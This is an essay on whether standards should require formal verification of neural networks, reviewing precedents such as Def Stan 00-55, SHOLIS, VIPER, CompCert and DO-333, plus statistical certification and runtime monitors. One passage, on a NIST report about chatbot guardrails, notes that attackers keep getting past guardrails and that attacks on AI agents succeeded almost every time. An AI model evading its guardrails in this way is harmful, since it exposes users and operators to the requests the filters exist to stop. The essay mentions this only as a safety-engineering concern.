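Britain's nuclear regulator ran into a similar problem when it demanded formal verification of the protection software for the Sizewell B reactor. The American supplier had already written about 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification. Jones and Thomas report that between 1989 and 1993, a team that grew to more than 80 people spent £7 million on the analysis. In a review, the reactor's operator attributed the cost largely to translating the existing documents into mathematics by hand.

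### Did the mandate improve the tools?

Supporters of mandatory formal verification for neural networks expect it to create demand for better verifiers. Def Stan 00-55 created some demand for verifiers. Escher Technologies quotes an engineer at General Dynamics UK who chose Escher's software because General Dynamics had to meet the standard at the highest integrity level. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, considered the standard particularly significant for users of the Z notation because it made formal methods compulsory in a large and influential industry.

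Work under the standard also led to better tools. Chapman writes that SHOLIS exposed many weaknesses in the main SPARK tool, and that Praxis fixed many of them in later releases. The ministry put several examples from the project into the 1997 edition of the standard so other suppliers could learn from them.

But work on these tools began before the mandate. SPARK and its rival MALPAS grew out of research on detecting malicious code at a government laboratory in Malvern, which also designed the VIPER processor. The government declassified the research in the 1970s. The first version of SPARK dates from 1987, two years before the ministry published its draft. Researchers at Oxford developed Z in the early 1980s, partly under a contract with IBM.

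Public money was another important cause. From 1983 to 1987, the government's Alvey programme invested £350 million, at 1982 prices, in information technology research, including formal methods. Computers also became much faster. Around 2000, Chapman estimated that machine resources had grown about a hundredfold since SHOLIS, so a team could repeat all the project's proofs overnight.

The standard also seems to have spread slowly. In 2000, nine years after the ministry issued the interim version, King and colleagues still believed that SHOLIS had been the first project completed under it. More recently, Facebook and Amazon have adopted formal methods without any standard requiring them to. Peter O'Hearn, who led the work at Facebook, told Jones that it succeeded because the tools were suitable and engineers now know more computer science. The mandate probably sped up the development of some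 British tools, but its effect cannot be separated from the effects of funding, faster computers and other customers' demands.

Even the prospect of a mandate can discourage companies from using proofs. NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain, considered a new system that Praxis's successor, Altran, would build using Z and SPARK. At a meeting Thomas attended, someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always demand such strong evidence in future. NATS went ahead anyway.

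### Aviation gives credit for proofs

The 1992 aviation software standard DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an alternative means of showing compliance, and applicants had to persuade the authorities to accept them. Joyce (2011) reports in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that even Airbus apparently did not find this easy for the A380 airliner. Industry users asked for clearer rules. One wanted the standard to explain how to handle formal methods when an applicant used them, but not to recommend them.

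The result was DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C in 2011. It applies only when an applicant wants to replace some tests with formal analysis. The applicant can use as much or as little formal analysis as it likes, but must justify that the method is sound and that the mathematical version of each requirement represents the original faithfully or cautiously. Joyce, who helped draft the supplement, stresses that some testing is always necessary.

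Tests of aircraft software must also cover the code's structure, because code that no test runs may reveal a missing requirement or an unwanted function. Proofs don't run the code, so DO-333 requires other checks instead. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), the applicant must justify every assumption behind the proofs, show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input, check that data flows only where the design allows, and look for code that serves no requirement.

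Companies have a financial reason to use this option, because projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, according to an estimate that Moy and Ledinot cite. At Airbus, engineers write a contract for each small piece of a program, stating what it may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. A tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract. These proofs have replaced some unit tests on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Airbus found that they reduced overall effort, mainly because engineers can easily repeat them after a change, but Moy and Ledinot give no percentage. Airbus still tests how the pieces work together, because it writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language.

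Dassault Aviation has experimented with proofs that the flight control software of its Falcon business jets can cope with abnormal inputs. A typical unit has about 50,000 lines of code and a few hundred conditions that must always hold. One analysis tool proves about 85% of these conditions, and other provers handle the rest. Setting up the analysis takes about one person-month. The manual review it replaces takes equally long, but engineers would have to repeat it for each release. Dassault therefore saves no time on the first release and about one person-month on each later one.

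Moy and Ledinot's co-authors come from Airbus, research laboratories and companies that develop such tools, so they have reasons to present the methods favourably. Airbus also started moving the technology into its operational teams in 2001, and Dassault started its experiments in 2004, years before DO-333 existed. The supplement made an existing practice easier to certify. This history is better evidence that companies will use proofs when doing so saves them money than that a change in the rules creates the tools.

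### Recommendations and optional levels

IEC 61508 only "highly recommends" formal methods at its highest integrity level. According to Jones and Thomas, major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make them compulsory at that level. It is unclear how many teams follow the recommendation, partly because it is so vague.

In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin points out that the term "formal methods" covers many techniques. A company that asked a summer intern to prove that a design meets its requirements could say it had used formal methods, even if the intern had misunderstood the requirements or the engineers had since changed the design. Ladkin lists 26 specific tasks, such as proving that code matches its design, so that an assessor can ask about each one. He also wants the standard to require certain results, including a rigorous demonstration that the design fulfils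 the safety requirements. A clause that required only "formal verification" of neural networks would be just as easy to satisfy with little work.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has seven assurance levels. Only the top level, EAL7, requires a formally verified design. Few products have reached it, and they include very simple devices such as data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Praxis built MULTOS CA to the top level of ITSEC, an earlier European scheme. It wrote only about 30% of the system in SPARK, mainly the parts that enforced security, because it judged that using SPARK throughout would be impractical.

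### What carries over to neural networks

These programs all had written requirements that engineers could express mathematically. The most productive proofs on SHOLIS were about the specification, before most of the code existed. A network that recognises pedestrians has no comparable specification to check, so requiring proofs for such networks would not bring the largest benefit that King and colleagues measured.

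The precedent fits networks with a few physical inputs better. Engineers can write down what a collision-avoidance or dosing network must do. Julian and Kochenderfer found design flaws when their safety proofs for collision avoidance failed, much as the SHOLIS team had. The savings at Dassault might also carry over, because engineers can rerun the verifier on a retrained network without writing a new specification if the property stays the same. However, the retrained network may take longer to verify or exceed the time limit.

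Sizewell B and the failed SPARK project suggest that engineers should plan for verification from the start. For neural networks, this could mean certified training, which can make an image classifier much less accurate. Lockheed's programmers, by contrast, wrote SPARK at close to the normal speed for Ada, and the language did not make the aircraft's software less capable.

The ministry's reason for dropping its mandate applies to networks too. Many manufacturers buy or adapt a network that another company has trained, and may know little about how it was made. They can run a verifier if they have the weights, but they may be unable to retrain the network when a proof fails.

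The companies that called 00-55 unworkable in 1989 were at least partly wrong, since the SHOLIS team met most of the standard's demands within a decade. King and colleagues partly credit the simple design, with one program running on one processor, and doubt they could have achieved as much on a widely distributed system. Today's complaints that verifiers are too slow for large networks could become outdated too, and steady demand might help. But the suppliers of the 1990s could already write down their requirements and lacked practical tools for checking them, while the makers of perception networks still don't know how to write the requirement.

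## Does the label "formally verified" mislead?

Opponents of a requirement predict that buyers will take "formally verified" to mean "safe". The best-documented dispute over such a label concerns VIPER, a microprocessor that the UK Ministry of Defence launched in the late 1980s. The ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) designed it for equipment in which a fault could kill people, such as aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems.

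### A chip sold as proved correct

VIPER's designers, John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw, kept the chip simple so that people could analyse it. It had few instructions, did not let outside events interrupt a program, and halted when it detected an error. In April 1988, a defence minister told Parliament that he expected the ministry to use VIPER in critical equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

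RSRE's director called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to an article in *The Independent* that the RISKS Digest (1991) reprinted. Charter Technologies, which held a licence to develop software for VIPER, advertised a proof that the chip met its specification.

The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level stated what each instruction does to the memory and registers. The "major-state" level broke each instruction into steps, such as fetching it from memory. The block level described the main units of the processor, and the gate level described the circuit. A complete proof of the design had to show that the gate-level circuit correctly implements the top level.

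| Connection | What RSRE and its consultant did |
|---|---|
| Top level to major-state level | Completed a machine-checked proof |
| Top level to block level | Analysed the block level but did not prove that it matched |
| Block level to gates | Ran more than 6,000 simulation patterns without proving that they covered every case |
| Gates to physical chip | Tested actual chips; no proof |

### What Cohn proved

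RSRE hired Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, to carry out the machine-checked proofs. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988) describes the first. At the major-state level, every instruction follows one of 24 sequences of steps. For each sequence, Cohn used a theorem-proving program to work out the combined effect of the steps and show that it equalled the single change stated at the top level. She also proved that no other sequence was possible. The work took six months and more than a million elementary logical inferences.

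This proof was complete, but it covered only the order of events. Both levels used the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not need to establish that VIPER added correctly. Cohn writes in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that nobody could usefully call the chip "verified" on that basis.

The second proof was meant to deal with arithmetic. Cohn worked out what the block-level design did for every kind of instruction, but she didn't prove that the results matched the top level, because resources were limited and nobody had developed the necessary theory of bit strings for the proof program. For example, addition produces a 34-bit sum at the top level and a 33-bit sum at the block level, and both levels keep only the last 32 bits. The two answers ought to be equal, since only the leading bits differ, but even this remained unproved. Cohn gave the unfinished analysis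 to the designers, who read it and found no obvious errors.

Her work did uncover mistakes in the written descriptions. In one, the processor checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. The mistakes invalidated Cullyer's earlier hand proof. They did not show up in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Cohn found this worrying as well as lucky, because if errors in the descriptions don't reach the chips, a proof about the descriptions provides less assurance about the chips.

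### What the NASA review found missing

NASA commissioned an independent review from Computational Logic. Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) examined each connection between the levels and found the largest gap at the bottom.

RSRE had compared the gates with the block level using a method it called "intelligent exhaustion". Simulating every possible input would have taken far too long. But if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one run covers both cases. Engineers can combine many such savings, and the simulation is as good as a proof if the remaining patterns still cover every input, but RSRE never proved that its patterns did. The method also couldn't handle the whole 32-bit arithmetic unit, so RSRE checked it in eight four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering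 arguments for the complete unit.

The top-level specification also had gaps. It didn't cover an operator resetting the chip, or the chip halting when the memory failed to respond. The designers had added the halting feature for safety, but even a finished proof would not have covered it. The specification didn't define negative numbers either, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program adds two signed numbers correctly.

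Brock and Hunt concluded that the claims of formal verification were "unfounded". They accepted that RSRE had simulated and checked the design extensively, and praised it for specifying the chip more thoroughly than engineers usually did. Hunt had verified his own processor, and the review repeatedly compares VIPER unfavourably with that chip's successor. But VIPER's designers did not dispute the main finding. Kershaw wrote in the review's foreword that the proof was incomplete in several areas of arithmetic. He added that in August 1989 RSRE had rechecked the gates of a newer version with a better method, and had confirmed everything except some comparison circuits that were too large for the method to handle.

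### The dispute over "proof"

By 1990, the chip's first civilian customer, the Australian company Teknis, was threatening to sue. Teknis was using VIPER in an A$12 million railway signalling project and wanted assurances that the chip lived up to the claims. The ministry replied that this was "a matter of interpretation of the words used", according to a *Computer Weekly* article reproduced in Windley's *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (1990).

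MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, argued that the VIPER controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. To a logician, a proof is a chain of valid steps in an explicit logic. An engineer might also accept exhaustive simulation or a careful informal argument. Some critics said that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip, because chips wear out and break. Kershaw accepted this last point.

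Even so, the ministry's answer was weak. Cohn reports that RSRE's own designers understood "verification" to mean complete, formal proof in an explicit logic. By that standard, the work did not support the claim of a proof down to the gates.

In May 1991, a minister defended the VIPER chip in Parliament. He said that theoreticians disagreed about whether it was "proved", but that nobody had found an error in its design and no other commercial microprocessor had been as rigorously documented and tested (Hansard, 1991). He also said that the ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical computer system.

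Charter Technologies had sued the ministry that January for negligent misrepresentation. It alleged that RSRE had not proved the design and that Charter had therefore wasted its money, staff and time. The ministry denied the allegations and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and prepared to go into liquidation in June. Its managing director blamed the losses on both VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. Charter also dropped the case, so no court ruled on how much a seller must have proved before advertising a proof.

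The VIPER case is good evidence that sellers can overstate a proof and that a dispute over the wording can be expensive. It is weaker evidence that the label made anyone less safe, since no chip was known to have failed. VIPER's proof was also unfinished, whereas a neural network verifier that returns "proved" has normally finished its task. With networks, readers are more likely to mistake a complete proof of one part for a proof of the whole product.

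### Bugs next to the verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for this problem in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their copies of data consistent, even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are hard to implement correctly, so the developers of all three had written machine-checked proofs.

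Fonseca and colleagues read the code, fed the systems unusual inputs and network faults, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system carries out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
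| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Some of the bugs were serious. A user of Verdi could hide a second command inside an ordinary request, causing the server to give wrong answers to later requests. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from everyone using the server that should have received it. The proofs were still valid because they assumed that neither problem would occur.

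Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs in three verified prototypes for more than eight months and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many. The bugs they did find were in connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which usually came to only a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Their testing tool for these parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They caution that three prototypes are a small sample.

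Safety engineers disagreed about how to interpret the study. In a mailing-list message titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Derek Jones (2017) argued that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques for the same money. This criticism is fair because the study doesn't show whether proof was the best use of the developers' time. Jones had also quoted the paper's unfavorable findings but not the favorable ones, and he conceded this when another list member supplied the missing passage.

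### A verified compiler and its unverified parts

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. An error in the translation can make a correct program misbehave. CompCert is a compiler for the language C whose developers proved that its translation preserves a program's behaviour.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if versions built by different compilers gave different outputs, at least one compiler had a bug. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs in three years. One widely distributed compiler mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it always returned true.

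Every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point, including CompCert, but CompCert's errors came from parts that its developers had not proved correct. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a blog post about this work, quotes the researchers as saying that the proved part of CompCert had none of the middle-stage translation bugs they had found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, the CompCert version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

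CompCert had bugs, but it was by far the most reliable compiler in the test. It would have been wrong to read "verified compiler" as "compiler without bugs", but the bugs were not a good reason to dismiss the label, given how much more reliable CompCert was than the others.

The same division applies to a product with a neural network. Suppose engineers prove that a network is robust for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The camera supplies values from 0 to 255, and the programmer who connects the two forgets to divide by 255. Almost every image is then outside the set that the proof covers. The proof is correct and the data sheet can truthfully mention it, but the product may still fail as soon as it is used. A simple test of the whole product would probably reveal the mistake.

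### What readers think the label means

A claim about part of a program can easily become a claim about the whole when qualifications are dropped. *Compiler correctness*, an online encyclopaedia entry, states that CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code bugs. It omits that this was true only of a development version, and that the researchers had found such bugs in CompCert's unproved parts.

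But such examples don't show how often buyers are misled, or whether they behave differently as a result. Cohn warned that the word "verified" must not create a "false sense of security", and Cullen and colleagues made a similar prediction about robustness certificates, but neither measured what readers believed. Fonseca and colleagues studied programs, and Brock and Hunt studied documents. The central empirical claim about false assurance therefore rests on some plausible predictions and a few cases, none of which involves a neural network.

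Researchers could test whether the label misleads by giving three groups of purchasing engineers otherwise identical descriptions of a pedestrian detector. The first group would read "formally verified", the second would read the exact property that was verified, and the third would read only the test results. Each engineer would then estimate the chance of a missed pedestrian and decide how much further testing to pay for. If the first group asked for much less testing than the second, the label would be causing false assurance that a precise statement reduces. If all three groups asked for the same amount, opponents of requiring verification would have to give up one of their main arguments.

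The label may also be losing some of its meaning. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, software researcher Keles (2026) recalls that people used to assume a verified program had a meaningful proof, because proofs took great effort and researchers staked their reputations on them. Other specialists also reviewed the best-known proofs and built on them. AI systems now write so many proofs that Keles guesses the volume of "formally verified" software has grown a thousandfold. Readers can no longer infer from the label that an expert spent years choosing the right property.

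A mandate could also make the label misleading. When few companies verify their networks, the label suggests that a company takes unusual care. If every company has to verify, the label shows only that the company met the minimum, and buyers who still take it as a sign of unusual care will overrate the product.

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to state which properties of a program someone has proved. Some developers already come close to this. Keles notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed the limits of their proofs when they announced recent verification projects. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, an announcement about a processor core, explains what kind of proof the engineers completed and warns against relying on any single verification technique "in isolation". The claims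 by VIPER's promoters that Cohn criticised included no such warning. Marketing in AI can still be vague. For example, Numalis tells customers that its tool helps them meet ISO/IEC 24029-2 without naming a property of any network.

### Tests and audits mislead too

Supporters of a requirement can reply that other kinds of evidence also create false assurance. Some of the compilers that produced wrong code when tested with Csmith were in routine use for safety-critical equipment. Their makers had tested them mainly with fixed collections of programs, which Yang and colleagues judged inadequate for quality control. According to the UK Defence Journal, senior defence officials told a British minister that the army's Ajax armoured vehicle was "demonstrably safe", but 35 soldiers later reported symptoms consistent with noise and vibration injuries during an exercise in November 2025. If the risk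 of misreading ruled out a kind of evidence, standards could not require tests or safety cases either.

The limits of a stated property are also easier to see than those of a test score. Suppose one manufacturer reports that its sign reader is 96% accurate, and another reports a proof that no brightness change of up to 2% alters the answer on any of 1,000 listed images. A reader can see that the proof does not cover fog, stickers or a 5% change. To find the weaknesses in the accuracy figure, the reader has to learn where the test images came from and how they differ from real roads. Brock and Hunt could list exactly what was missing from VIPER's proof because it was supposed to show something definite, that the gates conform to the specification, whereas a claim that the chip was "thoroughly tested" would have been much harder to refute.

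This advantage disappears if the manufacturer publishes only the words "formally verified", which are as vague as "tested". The reader also needs to see the evidence and have the expertise to judge it. RSRE received Cohn's critical report in May 1988. The Australian railway adopted VIPER at the end of that year, and Charter said it did not see the report until mid-1989.

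## Do proofs displace testing and system-level safety work?

A requirement to prove properties of neural networks could make products less safe even if every buyer understood the proofs. Manufacturers have limited budgets for safety, and opponents fear that engineers who work on proofs will have less time for hazard analysis (working out what could go wrong and how much harm it would do), field testing, monitoring and backup systems.

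Requiring formal verification makes a product less safe only if the manufacturer cuts other safety work to produce the proofs, and that work would have prevented more harm than the proofs do. Suppose a company has ten safety engineers and moves two of them to proofs that prevent 1% of accidents. If those two would have prevented 4% by testing on the road, the requirement has made the product less safe. If the company instead hires two more engineers for the proofs, the product becomes slightly safer and costs more.

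### Evidence from ordinary software

Researchers could test whether required proofs displace other safety work by recording how many hours manufacturers spend on each kind of work before and after a requirement takes effect. They would also need to track similar manufacturers outside the rule and count the faults that reach customers. Nobody appears to have published such a study, for neural networks or for ordinary software. Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler (2002) note that people widely regard formal methods as expensive, and they discuss cheaper uses, such as generating tests automatically. The expense makes displacement plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

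The closest evidence comes from SHOLIS, a helicopter-landing system whose developers had to produce proofs under Def Stan 00-55. King and colleagues report that safety management and engineering took 7% of the total effort, as did the proofs. In principle, the team could have skipped the proofs and put that effort into doubling its safety work, but nobody knows how much safety engineering it would have done without them. The Ministry of Defence also required hazard analysis and testing, so the team could not drop either.

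The SHOLIS developers had planned to write the annotations needed for proof along with the code. When time ran short, they postponed many of them, which delayed the proofs, so that they could hand the code to the independent checking team. Proof did replace one safeguard, the checks for errors such as overflow that Ada programs normally make while they run. The team switched these checks off to make the program fast enough, and relied on its proofs that no such error could occur. If one of those proofs was wrong, these checks could not catch the error.

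Some proofs are meant to replace other work. DO-333, for example, lets aircraft manufacturers replace some tests with proofs. This does no harm if the proofs cover everything the tests would have covered.

### From an algorithm's accuracy to a product's safety

In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee compares an image-recognition algorithm that classifies 97% of pictures correctly with a common target for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is per picture and aviation engineers usually state the second per hour of operation. But the gap is so wide that the committee doubts machine learning alone can close it. Engineers therefore need system-level safety work to build a safe system from parts that are not safe enough by themselves.

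Engineers can reduce missed obstacles by adding sensors that fail in different circumstances. If a camera system misses 3 obstacles in 100, a radar misses 1 in 100, and the misses are independent, both will miss about 3 in 10,000. Heavy rain might affect both sensors at once, which would make the combined rate much worse. The National Academies committee also wants networks to output uncertainty estimates, so that a car can slow down when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead.

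Some failures occur because the network learned to rely on irrelevant features. One network told bears from dogs partly by using snow in the background. A proof of local robustness to small changes in brightness would not reveal this, because those changes leave the snow in the picture. Engineers can find the problem by changing the backgrounds of test images.

The committee gives formal methods a small role in this work. It calls the kinds of attack that robustness proofs cover "highly restrictive" and concludes that engineers must rely on testing for large networks. It lists better verification methods as one of ten research gaps. It also suggests that proofs about realistic changes, such as different weather, may matter more for safety than proofs about small changes to pixels.

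The committee described the field at the end of 2024, and verifiers have improved since. It said that networks such as VGG-16 would need more memory-efficient tools, but the winner of the 2026 competition settled every check on VGG-16, although some were easy. The committee also objected that nobody knows how to state mathematically that an image contains a car, and this is still true.

A proof requirement could also delay corrections to a network. A self-driving car will meet vehicles and objects that its training data did not include. According to the National Academies committee, manufacturers need a continuous process for detecting them, collecting data about them and retraining the network. If a standard required new proofs after each retraining, manufacturers might retrain less often or release corrections later. A standard could reduce this risk by letting manufacturers release urgent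 corrections before completing the proofs.

But system-level testing is itself immature, so proofs would not be displacing an established alternative. The committee found that researchers mostly evaluate networks in isolation, and that methods for evaluating complete systems in their real surroundings are even less developed. It also pointed out that engineers cannot check before release whether the novel objects in their tests resemble those the product will encounter.

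### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Statistical certification estimates how often a network fails, without trying to prove that it never does. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate in *Bounding the Black Box*. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of conditions ε, such as the amount of glare a camera must tolerate. The developer then samples inputs within that range and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The network passes if the limit is no higher than δ.

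For each of many images, a tool called RoMA does the following:

1. It creates random variations of the image within the permitted range.
2. It runs the network on each one and records the highest score given to a wrong class.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and rescales them if they don't.
4. It uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong class would score high enough to count as a failure.

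A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). To keep that chance below α, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²).

For 99% confidence (α = 0.01) and a margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01), this gives about 23,000 images. *gRoMA* (2023) used 100 images per class in its experiments, which gives a margin of about 15 percentage points at the same confidence.

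Levy and Perl use aviation's one in a billion as an example of the margin δ and say that developers can calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the result, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a billion images per second would need 73 years.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for very rare failures. A tester can instead count failures directly. If the failure rate were δ, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − δ)ⁿ, which falls below 1% when n reaches about 4.6/δ:

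| Failure rate or margin | Images needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Images needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,000 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| One in a billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

A manufacturer would struggle to collect 4.6 billion independent, correctly labelled photographs of pedestrians, although a computer could process that many. The aviation target is per hour, while these figures are per image. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every wrong answer counted as a failure, the network would need an error rate of about one in 100 trillion images to meet the target.

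The more practical part of the proposal is a *risk budget*, which divides the permitted failures among different conditions:

P_total ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ.

Here ωᵢ is how often the product meets condition i. Suppose δ is 0.01%. Glare affects 5% of driving and causes failures 0.1% of that time, which contributes 0.005%. Scratches on the lens affect 1% of driving and cause failures 0.2% of that time, which contributes 0.002%. Sensor noise is always present and causes failures 0.002% of the time, which contributes another 0.002%. The total is 0.009%, which is below δ, so the network passes. Engineers can use this calculation to see where further work would reduce the most risk, which they can't see from a list of proved properties.

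RoMA needs no access to the network's weights, so it suits manufacturers that buy networks from other companies. In tests on small aircraft networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact results and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. Such estimates are useful for comparing networks but far too coarse to confirm a limit of one in a billion.

Statistical certificates can also create false assurance. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution, and that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region of inputs. RoMA also measures the effect of random variations, not deliberate attacks. The tools start only from images the network already classifies correctly, so a detector that misses 3% of pedestrians in ordinary photographs could still get a good result. The paper's case study of an automatic braking system describes the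 procedure but reports no measurements.

### A table that corrects the network

A *safety net* stores a correction for each mistake a network makes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center build safety nets for simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems. A large table gives the correct advisory for every point on a grid of possible encounters. The researchers train networks to imitate the table, run them on every grid point, and store the table's advisory wherever a network disagrees with it. In use, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, then uses the stored correction if there is one and the network's answer otherwise.

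| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers estimate that the original table needs at least 4,096 MiB of memory, while a current flight computer has about 512 MiB. Each safety net would fit in that space. A less accurate network would need more corrections, which would make the system larger, but the system would still agree with the table.

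Running the networks on every grid point is both a test and a proof, because the set of inputs is finite and the researchers leave none out. They don't need a verifier that analyses the inside of the network. They do need a correct answer for every point, so they cannot use the method for a camera network that recognises pedestrians. If the table contains dangerous advice, the safety net will repeat it.

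The published versions are also much simpler than the real systems. For turning advice, the speed of both aircraft is fixed at 200 feet per second. A grid covering the full range of speeds and distances would have about 10,000 times as many points per network. The published versions also round to a grid point, while the original systems interpolate between points, so an aircraft may get advice meant for a slightly different encounter.

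In an earlier version of the idea, a different team used formal verifiers to avoid this last problem. It divided a limited set of encounters into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. For each box where the proof failed, the team stored the table's advice. The failed proofs still made the system safer, because the engineers used them to find where it needed a fallback.

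### Monitoring and updating after release

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical argument for monitoring AI systems continuously instead of relying on a single check before release. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents the argument, which concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. To make attacks cost more than attackers can afford, NIST recommends teams that search for new attacks, frequent updates to block them, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

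Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The argument concerns any checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof, and the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs the prompt x".

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. A policy can forbid infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for some forbidden ones.
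2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
3. The search program consists of fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
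4. A program of fewer than n bits would then output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never confirm it.

Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any set of guardrails does not follow from the proof. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the shortest program that can produce the prompt, and a filter can block a harmful request without knowing that length. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all attacks, though it would make the chatbot useless.

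Experience better supports the practical advice, since attackers keep finding ways around guardrails. Vassilev cites research in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out formal verification of a fixed network. A complete verifier has finitely many cases to check in a ReLU network, although it may run out of time before it finishes. The case for continuous updating is strong for chatbots, because nobody can define all the ways people might phrase a harmful request. Monitoring is still useful for a dosing network with five inputs, but a proof can cover the whole permitted input range.

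### Proofs that support the rest of the system

Supporters of a requirement can reply that proofs and tests find different faults, so cutting proofs to pay for more tests would also leave gaps. On SHOLIS, proofs about the specification uncovered 11 operations with contradictory rules and 7 with missing cases. Tests of the complete system often uncovered wrong requirements or mistakes in translating them into mathematics, which a proof that the code matches the specification cannot reveal. In collision avoidance, Bak and Tran's formal analysis found dangerous encounters at ordinary speeds that their random simulations had missed.

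Proof can also reduce other verification work. SHOLIS ran critical and less critical software on the same processor. The team used automated analysis to show that the less critical parts could not interfere with critical data, so it needed full proofs of correct behaviour only for the critical parts. It still had to ensure that the less critical parts could not slow or stop the system.

Engineers can apply the same idea to a product with a neural network by proving properties of a small monitor that overrides the network. The European space standards body ECSS (2024) also treats an AI function as one part of a complete system, and gives guidance on connecting the parts with a "safety cage" architecture.

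Suppose a car travels at speed v, takes r seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate a. It needs a distance of

d = vr + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with r = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared, d is about 43 metres. A monitor can compare this distance with a radar measurement and brake if the gap is too small, whatever the network recommends. Programmers can write the monitor as a few lines of ordinary code and prove that it always follows this rule. They don't need a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, and they can retrain the network without having to repeat the proof.

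The monitor protects people only if the radar detects them and the road is dry enough for the vehicle to brake at the assumed rate. It may also brake for harmless objects, which can cause accidents. Engineers need hazard analysis and road tests to choose the braking rate and find out how often the radar fails. If the monitor relies on another neural network, for example to recognise fog, engineers again face the problem of verifying perception. The National Academies committee warns that such detectors also make errors.

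## Rules between a general mandate and no requirement

A standards committee has options between requiring proofs for every neural network and leaving the decision to manufacturers. It can require proofs only for networks that verifiers handle well, or it can make verification optional but regulate how manufacturers use and describe their proofs.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
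| Require proof only for small networks with written specifications at the highest risk level | Makers of a few kinds of controller | No known proposal; older software standards tie formal methods to risk |
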